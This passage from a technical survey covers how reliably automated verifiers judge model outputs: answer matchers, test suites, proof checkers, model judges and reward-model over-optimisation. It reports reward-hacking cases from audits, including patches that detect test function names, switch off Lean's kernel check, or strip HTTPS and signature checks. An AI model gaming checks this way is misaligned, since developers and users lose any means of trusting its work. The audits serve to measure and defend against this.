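where J is Youden's index. With p = 0.2, s = 0.26 and J = 0.8 this comes to 31%, which is just the gap between the 69% ceiling and 100%. The formula looks as if a higher J were always better, but s changes with the threshold too. Under the stricter threshold used earlier, J drops to 0.58 and s to 0.136, and the shortfall shrinks to 12%.

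### Where real systems depart from the models

These results apply to one problem at a time, with fixed values of p, t and f. Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, and averages over them mislead. Iyengar gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. For example, how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a given problem has a correlation of 0.80 with how often Gemma-7B solves it.

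Pooling outputs from different problems also overstates how well a verifier will work in best-of-N, which only compares outputs for the same problem. A learned scorer tends to give higher scores on easy problems, where most outputs are correct, so it can separate correct from wrong outputs across problems without separating them well within a problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Iyengar measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 when pooling all tasks and 0.75 within tasks.

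The verifier's rates also change with the generator. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the basic tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, which is a difference in precision. But Iyengar finds that f itself, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, rises with the generator's ability, presumably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right. This reduces the benefit of a better generator. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the ceiling rises from 69% to 90% when f stays at 0.1, but only to 82% when f doubles to 0.2.

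Independence is a fair assumption when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly without seeing its earlier attempts. It fails when an agent reads the verifier's feedback and tries again, because each attempt then depends on earlier verdicts. An agent that learns which tests it failed can write code to pass those tests, which raises f as well as p.

Training changes the generator, so p and f can move with every update, but the ceiling may still hold. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the reward is a fixed accept-or-reject verdict, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the original model's accepted outputs as the penalty goes to zero, and those are correct with probability a/s. This result describes the optimum for one prompt, and a training run may end up with a quite different mix of accepted outputs.

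## Audits of programmatic checks: how often the supposed ground truth is wrong

The calculations so far assumed that a verifier's true and false positive rates were known. Auditors can measure these rates for an answer matcher, a test suite or a proof checker by re-reading a fixed set of outputs themselves, asking language models to judge them, running more tests, or constructing outputs whose correctness they already know. These methods also produce errors, and some well-known figures changed after someone checked them.

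### Answer matchers mostly reject correct answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based matcher that is common in training software. They had a small reasoning model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but were rejected by the matcher. Two language models then compared each of these with the reference answer, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences of notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

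The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The false negative rate could be much lower. Suppose a generator answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and a matcher rejects all the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. Then 8 of the 28 rejected answers (29%) are correct, but the false negative rate is 10%. Xu and colleagues did not re-check the accepted answers, so their audit gives no false positive rate. Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a study that measured both on MATH-500. They also cite a comparison of rule-based and model-based verifiers in which the rule-based ones accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

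Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited verifiers without annotators by rewriting reference answers. Rejecting a rewrite that keeps the answer's value, such as one that only adds a full stop, must be a false negative, and accepting one that changes the value must be a false positive. Xin applied 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifier configurations. On the kinds of rewrite that each configuration is claimed to handle, they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Without the 2,000 reference answers Xin made up to cover rare forms, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%.

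The two lowest acceptance rates came from two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. In the default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. This configuration could accept an expression and then reject the same expression with a full stop after it. A benchmark score can therefore depend on a setting that papers rarely report. The 53.8% acceptance rate does not mean that nearly half of a model's correct answers are lost, because models don't produce such rewrites in equal proportions.

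Another of the four configurations compares the strings, then the numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, and then the expressions with algebra software. It crashed or failed to parse the input in 12.7% of cases, but accepted every equivalent answer that it managed to process. It also accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. These were all the cases where the reference was 10,000 or more, because an error of one is then within the tolerance, and none of the cases below 10,000. A policy cannot choose the reference answer, but it could learn that approximate arithmetic is good enough when the numbers are large.

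### Test suites accept wrong programs

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average to 764 by having ChatGPT write difficult inputs and then mutating those automatically. They compared each program's output with that of the reference solution. They tested 26 models and measured pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. The largest drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. One task asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, but it passed all the original tests. Two open models that ranked below ChatGPT on the original tests ranked above it on the longer suite.

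A longer test suite can also be wrong. For MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that extended tests reject. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

Larger benchmarks use real repositories. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project, a set of tests, and the developers' own fix, called the gold patch. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many of these tasks a wrong patch can pass. Claude Sonnet 4 was given the issue, the tests that the fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and wrote patches meant to pass without solving the issue. Rajan first reported that it succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks, or 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats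 as 28.5%. Rajan then compared the successful patches with the gold patches and found that on three of the 14 tasks the only passing "exploits" were the correct fix, which lowers the rate to 22.4%. One of the remaining exploits searches the call stack for the names of two test functions and behaves correctly only when it finds one of them.

This rate depends heavily on the attacker. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 57.8% of the tasks with a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch, or 32.0% when it could not see any of the gold patch. A different patch may still be a valid fix. Counting only patches that differ on an input the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

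An attack measures what the tests would accept, which may differ greatly from what models submit when they are trying to solve the task. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) therefore re-examined 4,487 passing submissions by frontier models on five coding benchmarks. For each submission, a language-model agent looked for requirements that it might violate and wrote a test for them. The test counted only if the gold patch passed it, the submission failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the tested behaviour. This refuted 1,545 submissions, or 34.4%. In one case, the benchmark's tests required a compressed file to be smaller than a baseline, and the model's program cut the file off one byte below the baseline, which made it impossible to decompress.

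| Benchmark | Submissions | Passed | Refuted | Refuted share of passes | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The last column estimates the false positive rate by dividing the refuted submissions by all the wrong ones, assuming that every submission the tests rejected was wrong. The refuted share of passes varies sevenfold between benchmarks, but the estimated false positive rate is about a quarter in each. SWE-bench Verified's low refuted share of 7.6% therefore seems to depend more on how many of its tasks the models can solve than on the quality of its tests. If the tests also rejected some correct submissions, the actual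 false positive rates are higher.

Rajan's audit of DeepSWE confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models as wrong (0.9%), whereas Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5%. Rajan used different submissions, left out tasks with known faults and describes the count as a lower bound, but most of the gap probably comes from different standards of proof. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two model reviewers both called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12. A similar share of patches therefore departs from the reference in both audits, and the error rate depends on which departures count as failures, a judgement both audits leave to language models.

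False positives also end up in training data. Developers fine-tuned the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 solutions kept because they passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these, and a model reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Another removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a login service.

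### Test suites also reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports errors in the opposite direction. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so many valid solutions fail before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task did not describe. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

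OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because models failed them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Tests like these can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from a later version of the software that the tests required but the issue did not.

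OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 27.4% broken, and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. Some faulty tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incorrect ones. Tests that check too little were the most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the automated review.

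The maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the tasks. Rajan attacked the repaired version and still got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of these patches used a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Adding tests to stop such patches can easily create false negatives. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits in SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the gold patch.

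### Proof checkers and the statements they check

A proof kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, so audits of formal benchmarks mostly examine the statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 defects that a program could certify, for instance by finding values that refute the statement. Neither number is an error rate, because several versions are copies of the same benchmark, a statement can trigger more than one warning, and 208 of the certified defects come from a single benchmark, ProverBench.

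Many warnings concern arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a value, so for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. This means a textbook formula copied symbol for symbol can change meaning. Other statements were wrong before anyone translated them. One ProverBench problem gives x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, where u = y − 2x, but x and u should be swapped. The Lean version also omits the definition of u, so x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 satisfy the equation but turn the conclusion into 0 = 1.

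By contrast, contradictory hypotheses made an early version of a problem in CombiBench, another of the five, trivial to prove. The problem defined the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period, but zero always counts as a period.

Defects like these can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 statements that were impossible to prove, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, some formal statements were weaker than the originals, and correcting the benchmark lowered pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

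Sometimes a proof passes without the kernel checking it. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug allowed one command to report success without the usual kernel check, and at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Rajan's attacker passed a task in Terminal-Bench 4.1 similarly, by defining a command that switched off the kernel's type check.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

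Most of these audits began with outputs that models had already written. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) instead tests verifiers before training by fuzzing, a standard software-testing technique that deliberately generates difficult inputs. The method takes tasks with known answers and produces near misses, such as a response that contains the right number but gives another as its final answer. It then runs a lenient and a strict variant of the verifier on each output and records both verdicts. Every output that only the lenient variant accepts points to a rule that may need tightening.

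Ray deliberately put realistic bugs in three kinds of verifier. Over ten runs, the lenient variants accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured model outputs that make other software do something, such as send an email) and 56% of wrong programs. The strict variants accepted none. Since Ray designed the bugs, the near misses and the strict rules, these rates show that the procedure can find such bugs, but not how common they are in practice.

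Adding the strict rules one at a time shows which ones matter. In mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut false positives from 100 to 28 out of 120, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. For tool calls, checking argument values made the largest improvement, cutting false positives from 374 to 187 out of 500. For code, the lenient check accepted programs that only printed the expected text. Rejecting those programs cut false positives from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests eliminated the rest.

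Ray also ran some of the near misses through existing tools. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A tool-call validator, jsonschema, also had no false positives, but only because it failed to parse any of the 80 outputs. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how many outputs the verifier could parse.

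Rajan uses a related method on tasks that ask for scientific results. The method corrupts the correct reference output by scaling, adding noise or deleting values, then submits it to the real grader. Five of the 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong output. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table, so it accepted results in which every optimum's location was "not a number". Rajan's language-model attackers had not broken any of these five graders, which suggests that attacks and deliberate corruption find different errors.

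### From fixed outputs to a policy under pressure

An audit of fixed outputs can show how often a check errs on them and in which direction, but training produces new outputs, and the policy may or may not find the check's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with leaky MBPP tests in which the rewarded errors did not grow over 800 training steps. They think static audits may still understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, though nobody has measured this directly.

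Audits probably miss many errors. On three of their benchmarks, Yao and colleagues tried an existing method that strengthens the tests before anyone has seen a submission. It caught only 9.9% of the submissions that their own audit refuted, because most of the errors depended on how a particular program was written. The environments in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system that trains organisations of AI agents, were audited before training but still received 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some faults were broken tasks, but others leaked answers. One environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the developers' own fix in the version history.

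Developers may not be able to tell from the reward curve that a checker is accepting wrong answers, since these earn the same reward as correct ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that developers cannot, in general, detect accepted errors from what they observe during training with verifiable rewards. Their correction uses additional audits of the policy's outputs.

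## Audits of learned verifiers: how often they are wrong, and on what

Rule-based answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while learned verifiers more often err by accepting wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds on MATH-500 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. According to Gupta and Joshi, the language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 10.4% and zero for the rule checker. If 20% of a generator's answers are correct, resampling against this model verifier can yield a correct answer at most 38% of the time, compared with up to 100% for the rule checker.

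Some learned verifiers err in the other direction. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the scorer AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong solutions were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot than a model's real mistakes. The two learned verifiers have similar values of Youden's index, 0.50 for the language model and 0.59 for the scorer, but the scorer's ceiling for the same generator is 88%.

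### Judges that see the reference answer

A judge has the easiest task when it only has to compare a response with a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on this task with 1,000 questions from 41 sources. Each question has one correct and one wrong response, and at least two people labelled every response.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set. Eighteen open models wrote about 1.45 million responses, and the team kept those on which five strong judges split three to two. People then labelled a sample of these, which left 1,000 responses, 291 of them correct. The team attributes this imbalance to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers.

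| Verifier | Accuracy, VerifyBench | Accuracy, VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 92.6% | 87.9% |

Math-Verify does badly on the standard set because half of the questions have multiple-choice or text answers, on which it is barely better than a coin toss. On the hard set, GPT-4o scores less than two points higher than it would by rejecting every answer. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B score low on the hard set partly because of how its items were selected, since both were among the five judges whose disagreements defined the set. On each item, two or three of the five judges were wrong, so their average accuracy had to be about 60% or lower.

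Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, also built their test set from disputed cases. They collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models and discarded those on which three sizes of Qwen2.5 agreed, then those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts. People labelled the rest. On this test set, Qwen2.5-7B was right 57.9% of the time, GPT-4o 76.4% and GPT-4.1 81.1%. CompassVerifier, which the team trained for this task, reached 85.0% with 3 billion parameters and 90.8% with 32 billion.

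Mathematics was the hardest subject. The largest CompassVerifier scored 84.1% on it and GPT-4.1 scored 66.6%. General models also had trouble with answers made up of a sequence of items, and often failed to detect that a response was cut off or repeated itself. Some mistakes come from misreading the question. For example, an equivalent formula is normally correct, but not if the question asks for a simplified expression. Yan and colleagues found judges rejecting correct sets of values because their order differed from the reference.

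CompassVerifier has an advantage on this test because its training data came from the same collection and filtering process as the test. On VerifyBench, gpt-oss-120b, a general model, beats it on the standard set and ties with it on the hard set. Training did make CompassVerifier less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced their own prompt with VerifyBench's, Qwen2.5-72B lost about 15 points on the hard set, while CompassVerifier-32B lost three. Verifiers from two other teams stopped following the instructions altogether.

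Both hard sets exclude every response on which the filtering judges agreed, including any that all the judges got wrong. A verifier's score on these sets therefore doesn't reflect the errors it shares with most other models.

Another benchmark named *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers on 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model, QwQ-32B, answered every question, and experts judged 45% of its answers correct. The verifiers saw either the final answer alone or the complete response, which averaged about 4,600 tokens. They could write either 8 tokens or up to 4,000.

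Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are more accurate but reject more correct answers, while general models accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. Trained verifiers are not always more accurate, however. Given the complete response and room to write, the trained verifier xVerify-8B-I was 90.1% accurate and accepted 85.5% of correct answers, while the general model Qwen3-14B was 91.1% accurate and accepted 93.7%. Since 45% of the answers were correct, these figures imply false positive rates of about 6% for xVerify and 11% for Qwen3. Although Qwen3 is slightly more accurate, it is less effective for resampling in some cases. If 20% of a generator's answers are correct, resampling until the verifier accepts one can raise that to at most 68% with Qwen3, compared with 78% with xVerify.

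Error rates differ widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. xVerify-8B-I accepted 96.5% of correct chemistry answers but only 55.8% of correct mathematics answers. Letting a judge write before giving its verdict can change the kind of errors it makes without reducing the total. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92% of correct mathematics answers when it had to give its verdict at once, but only 48% when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy stayed at 78% because it also rejected more wrong answers.

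### Judges and scorers without a reference

Developers often need verifiers for problems with no known answer. Yan and colleagues repeated their test with the reference answer removed from the prompt. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% for Qwen3-32B, from 94.0% to 75.8% for Qwen3-8B, and from 83.3% to 75.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy measured with references is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge finds errors without them.

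They also tested six reward models, which output only a score, by checking which of the two responses to each question scored higher. Four general reward models scored the correct response higher 62% to 70% of the time, and two domain-specific ones did so 76% and 78% of the time. This is an easier test than judging each response separately, yet most of the larger judges did better than all four general reward models even without a reference. One reward model scored the right response higher in 93% of pairs on RewardBench, a popular test of preferences between responses, but in only 63% here. It had apparently learned to recognise responses that people like, which helps little in deciding whether an answer is correct.

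The main advantage of direct scorers is speed. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a small one that takes as input the generator's internal representations of all the candidate answers together. It scores 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that chooses among them by generating text takes about 130 seconds. They argue that better calibration makes a verifier better at selecting answers. But best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates, so calibration matters more for their other application, in which generation stops once a candidate's score passes a threshold.

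### Difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a judge succeed or fail when it has no reference answer. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, each wrote 64 responses to each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged up to eight sampled responses per problem from every model, half of them correct where possible, by writing out its reasoning and giving a verdict. All of these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the patterns are informative.

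Problem difficulty, measured by how often the 15 models failed, mainly affected whether judges accepted correct responses. According to figures Gupta and Joshi take from the study, judges rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct response. Zhou and colleagues had another model examine GPT-4o's wrong rejections. In 39% of those on hard problems, it found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution.

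This habit can make a judge worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge has settled on a wrong one. It rejects every correct response and accepts any wrong response that chose the same option, which is half of the wrong responses if wrong choices are random. Its success rate is then 0% on correct responses and 50% on wrong ones, an average of 25%. Zhou and colleagues found averages below 50% on hard reasoning problems.

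The generator's strength mainly affected how often verifiers caught wrong responses. To compare generators fairly, the team used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

A weak generator often contradicts itself, makes arithmetic mistakes or stops without giving an answer, and a judge can notice these faults without being able to solve the problem. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case and then reason consistently from there, so the judge has to notice the missing case. To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong responses for surface errors. It found them less often in responses from stronger generators. Faulty answer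 keys may also contribute, because a strong generator's answers that are marked wrong are more likely to be correct.

This greatly reduces what a stronger generator gains from verification. Suppose that 20% of a weak generator's answers and 50% of a strong one's are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. With the two false positive rates above, 41% of the weak generator's accepted answers are correct, and 52% of the strong one's. Verification therefore adds 21 points for the weak generator and two for the strong one. In the experiments, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5 on one group of fairly easy mathematics problems. Over whole subject areas, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

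Models that solve more problems are better judges on average, but the size of the benefit depends on difficulty. The relation is close to a straight line on problems of medium difficulty and flattens on hard ones. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both averaged about 70% as judges. Being able to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee that a model will find a mistake in someone else's solution. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their scores as judges differed by about ten points.

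Zhou and colleagues also tested two judges that reason at length before answering. Unlike the other judges, these became better at rejecting wrong responses as problems got easier. But like the others, they missed more errors when the generator was stronger.

### Responses with no content

Some judges accept responses that contain no solution. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such responses on average and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Larger judges are not reliably safer. Qwen2.5-72B is 92% accurate on VerifyBench, but that benchmark consists of models' real attempts at the questions, so accuracy on it does not measure this weakness. In another comparison in the survey, simple patterns fooled judges that write out their reasoning in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that output only a score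 resisted them.

### Why nine judges are worth about two

Developers sometimes combine several models into a panel, hoping that their errors will cancel out. How far they do depends on the correlation between the errors. Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The variance of their average error is (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ), while the average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

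n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ, the correlation between two judges' errors, for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average φ was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, five judges are equivalent to about two independent votes, and adding more judges can never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

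The nine-judge panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges had erred independently at the same individual rates, the majority verdict would have been right on about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of these (9.1%), whereas a unanimous panel of independent judges would almost never be wrong.

Using models from different companies didn't help much. The most strongly correlated pair of judges was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. On RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%.

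A panel may still be better than one judge chosen blindly, because nobody can identify the best judge without labelled examples. The human labels are also imperfect, since some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and the majority view of 100 people may not be correct. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. The main task did not involve checking solutions, but Iyengar found that different judges often accept the same wrong MATH-500 answers, which suggests that the problem also occurs when judges check solutions.

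Correlation also weakens the stricter rule that every judge must accept. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) has one model check each chain of reasoning three times and treats the checks as independent. If they were, requiring all three to pass would cut a false positive rate of 10% to 0.1%. But if two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers and their verdicts on those answers have a correlation of 0.391, both will accept 0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%, of wrong answers, instead of the 1% expected under independence. Repeated checks by the same model are likely even more strongly correlated.

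### What static accuracy is worth

Accuracy on a fixed test set does predict something about training. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on the verdicts of several verifiers, and those that scored well on VerifyBench produced larger improvements, while weak ones could make the model worse. Liu and colleagues likewise got better results from training with CompassVerifier than with Math-Verify or general judges. But in several cases the more accurate verifier was not the better one to optimise against:

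- In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), model verifiers raised the share of correct answers accepted on one training set from 84% to 92%, but fine-tuning them for accuracy made them easier to exploit in training.
- Some checks in Gupta and Joshi's survey had a low initial error rate but led to collapse once the policy learned to trigger their false positives, while flipping the rewards on 40% of questions at random cost one model only about four points on MATH-500.
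- Program tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward in another study in the survey, but left accuracy on held-out problems unaffected.
- GPT-4o is a better judge than Qwen2.5-7B overall, but Zhou and colleagues found that filtering a strong generator's answers with either gave similarly small gains.

Search can also make verifier errors common that were once too rare to affect measured accuracy, as in the earlier example of the 0.1% of outputs. A verifier can also become less accurate as the policy's outputs change during training.

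## Experiments that draw more and more samples and let the verifier choose

Researchers can test how search affects a verifier's errors by keeping the generator fixed, drawing more and more samples, and grading the verifier's picks with a separate check. Any change in the true score then comes from selection alone. A trustworthy check is hard to find, since people mostly use learned verifiers where they have nothing better. Experiments so far have used answer keys, larger models, longer test suites and program execution as the separate check, and how reliable each result is depends partly on which of these it used.

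### Two historical results

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues published one of the earliest curves of this kind. They had a 6-billion-parameter verifier choose among solutions to grade-school word problems, and graded its choices by their final answers. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions per problem up to 400, then began to fall. They suggested that the risk of finding "adversarial" solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefit of searching. Nobody had designed these solutions to fool the verifier, and the generator never saw its scores. For most experiments they used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation. To improve accuracy further, they let several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer, which probably helps because the others can outvote a single overrated solution.

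Measuring such curves for open-ended writing would take a huge number of human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated the score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true score. In each pair of responses to the same instruction, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

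They measured search pressure by KL divergence, which for best-of-N follows from N alone. Rank the generator's possible outputs by proxy score, and let u be the share of outputs that score below a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples it has density Nuᴺ⁻¹, because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower and any of the N could be the winner. This density is also the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, so

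KL = ∫₀¹ Nuᴺ⁻¹ ln(Nuᴺ⁻¹) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives about 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Its derivation assumes that the generator almost never repeats an output. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a generator always writes the same answer, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero for every N.

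The gold score first rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's average score set to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- for best-of-N, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. If the true score peaks at 100 samples, the whole gain should be lost by about 5 million samples on this curve. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

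The team found these formulas by trial and error, and the second cannot hold close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 samples, then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies were more robust, with β falling smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. In best-of-N, α also changed smoothly with size, while in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every proxy. More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but training once on four times as many did.

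Policy size had less effect, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score and so gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for the same improvement. The two gold-score curves looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

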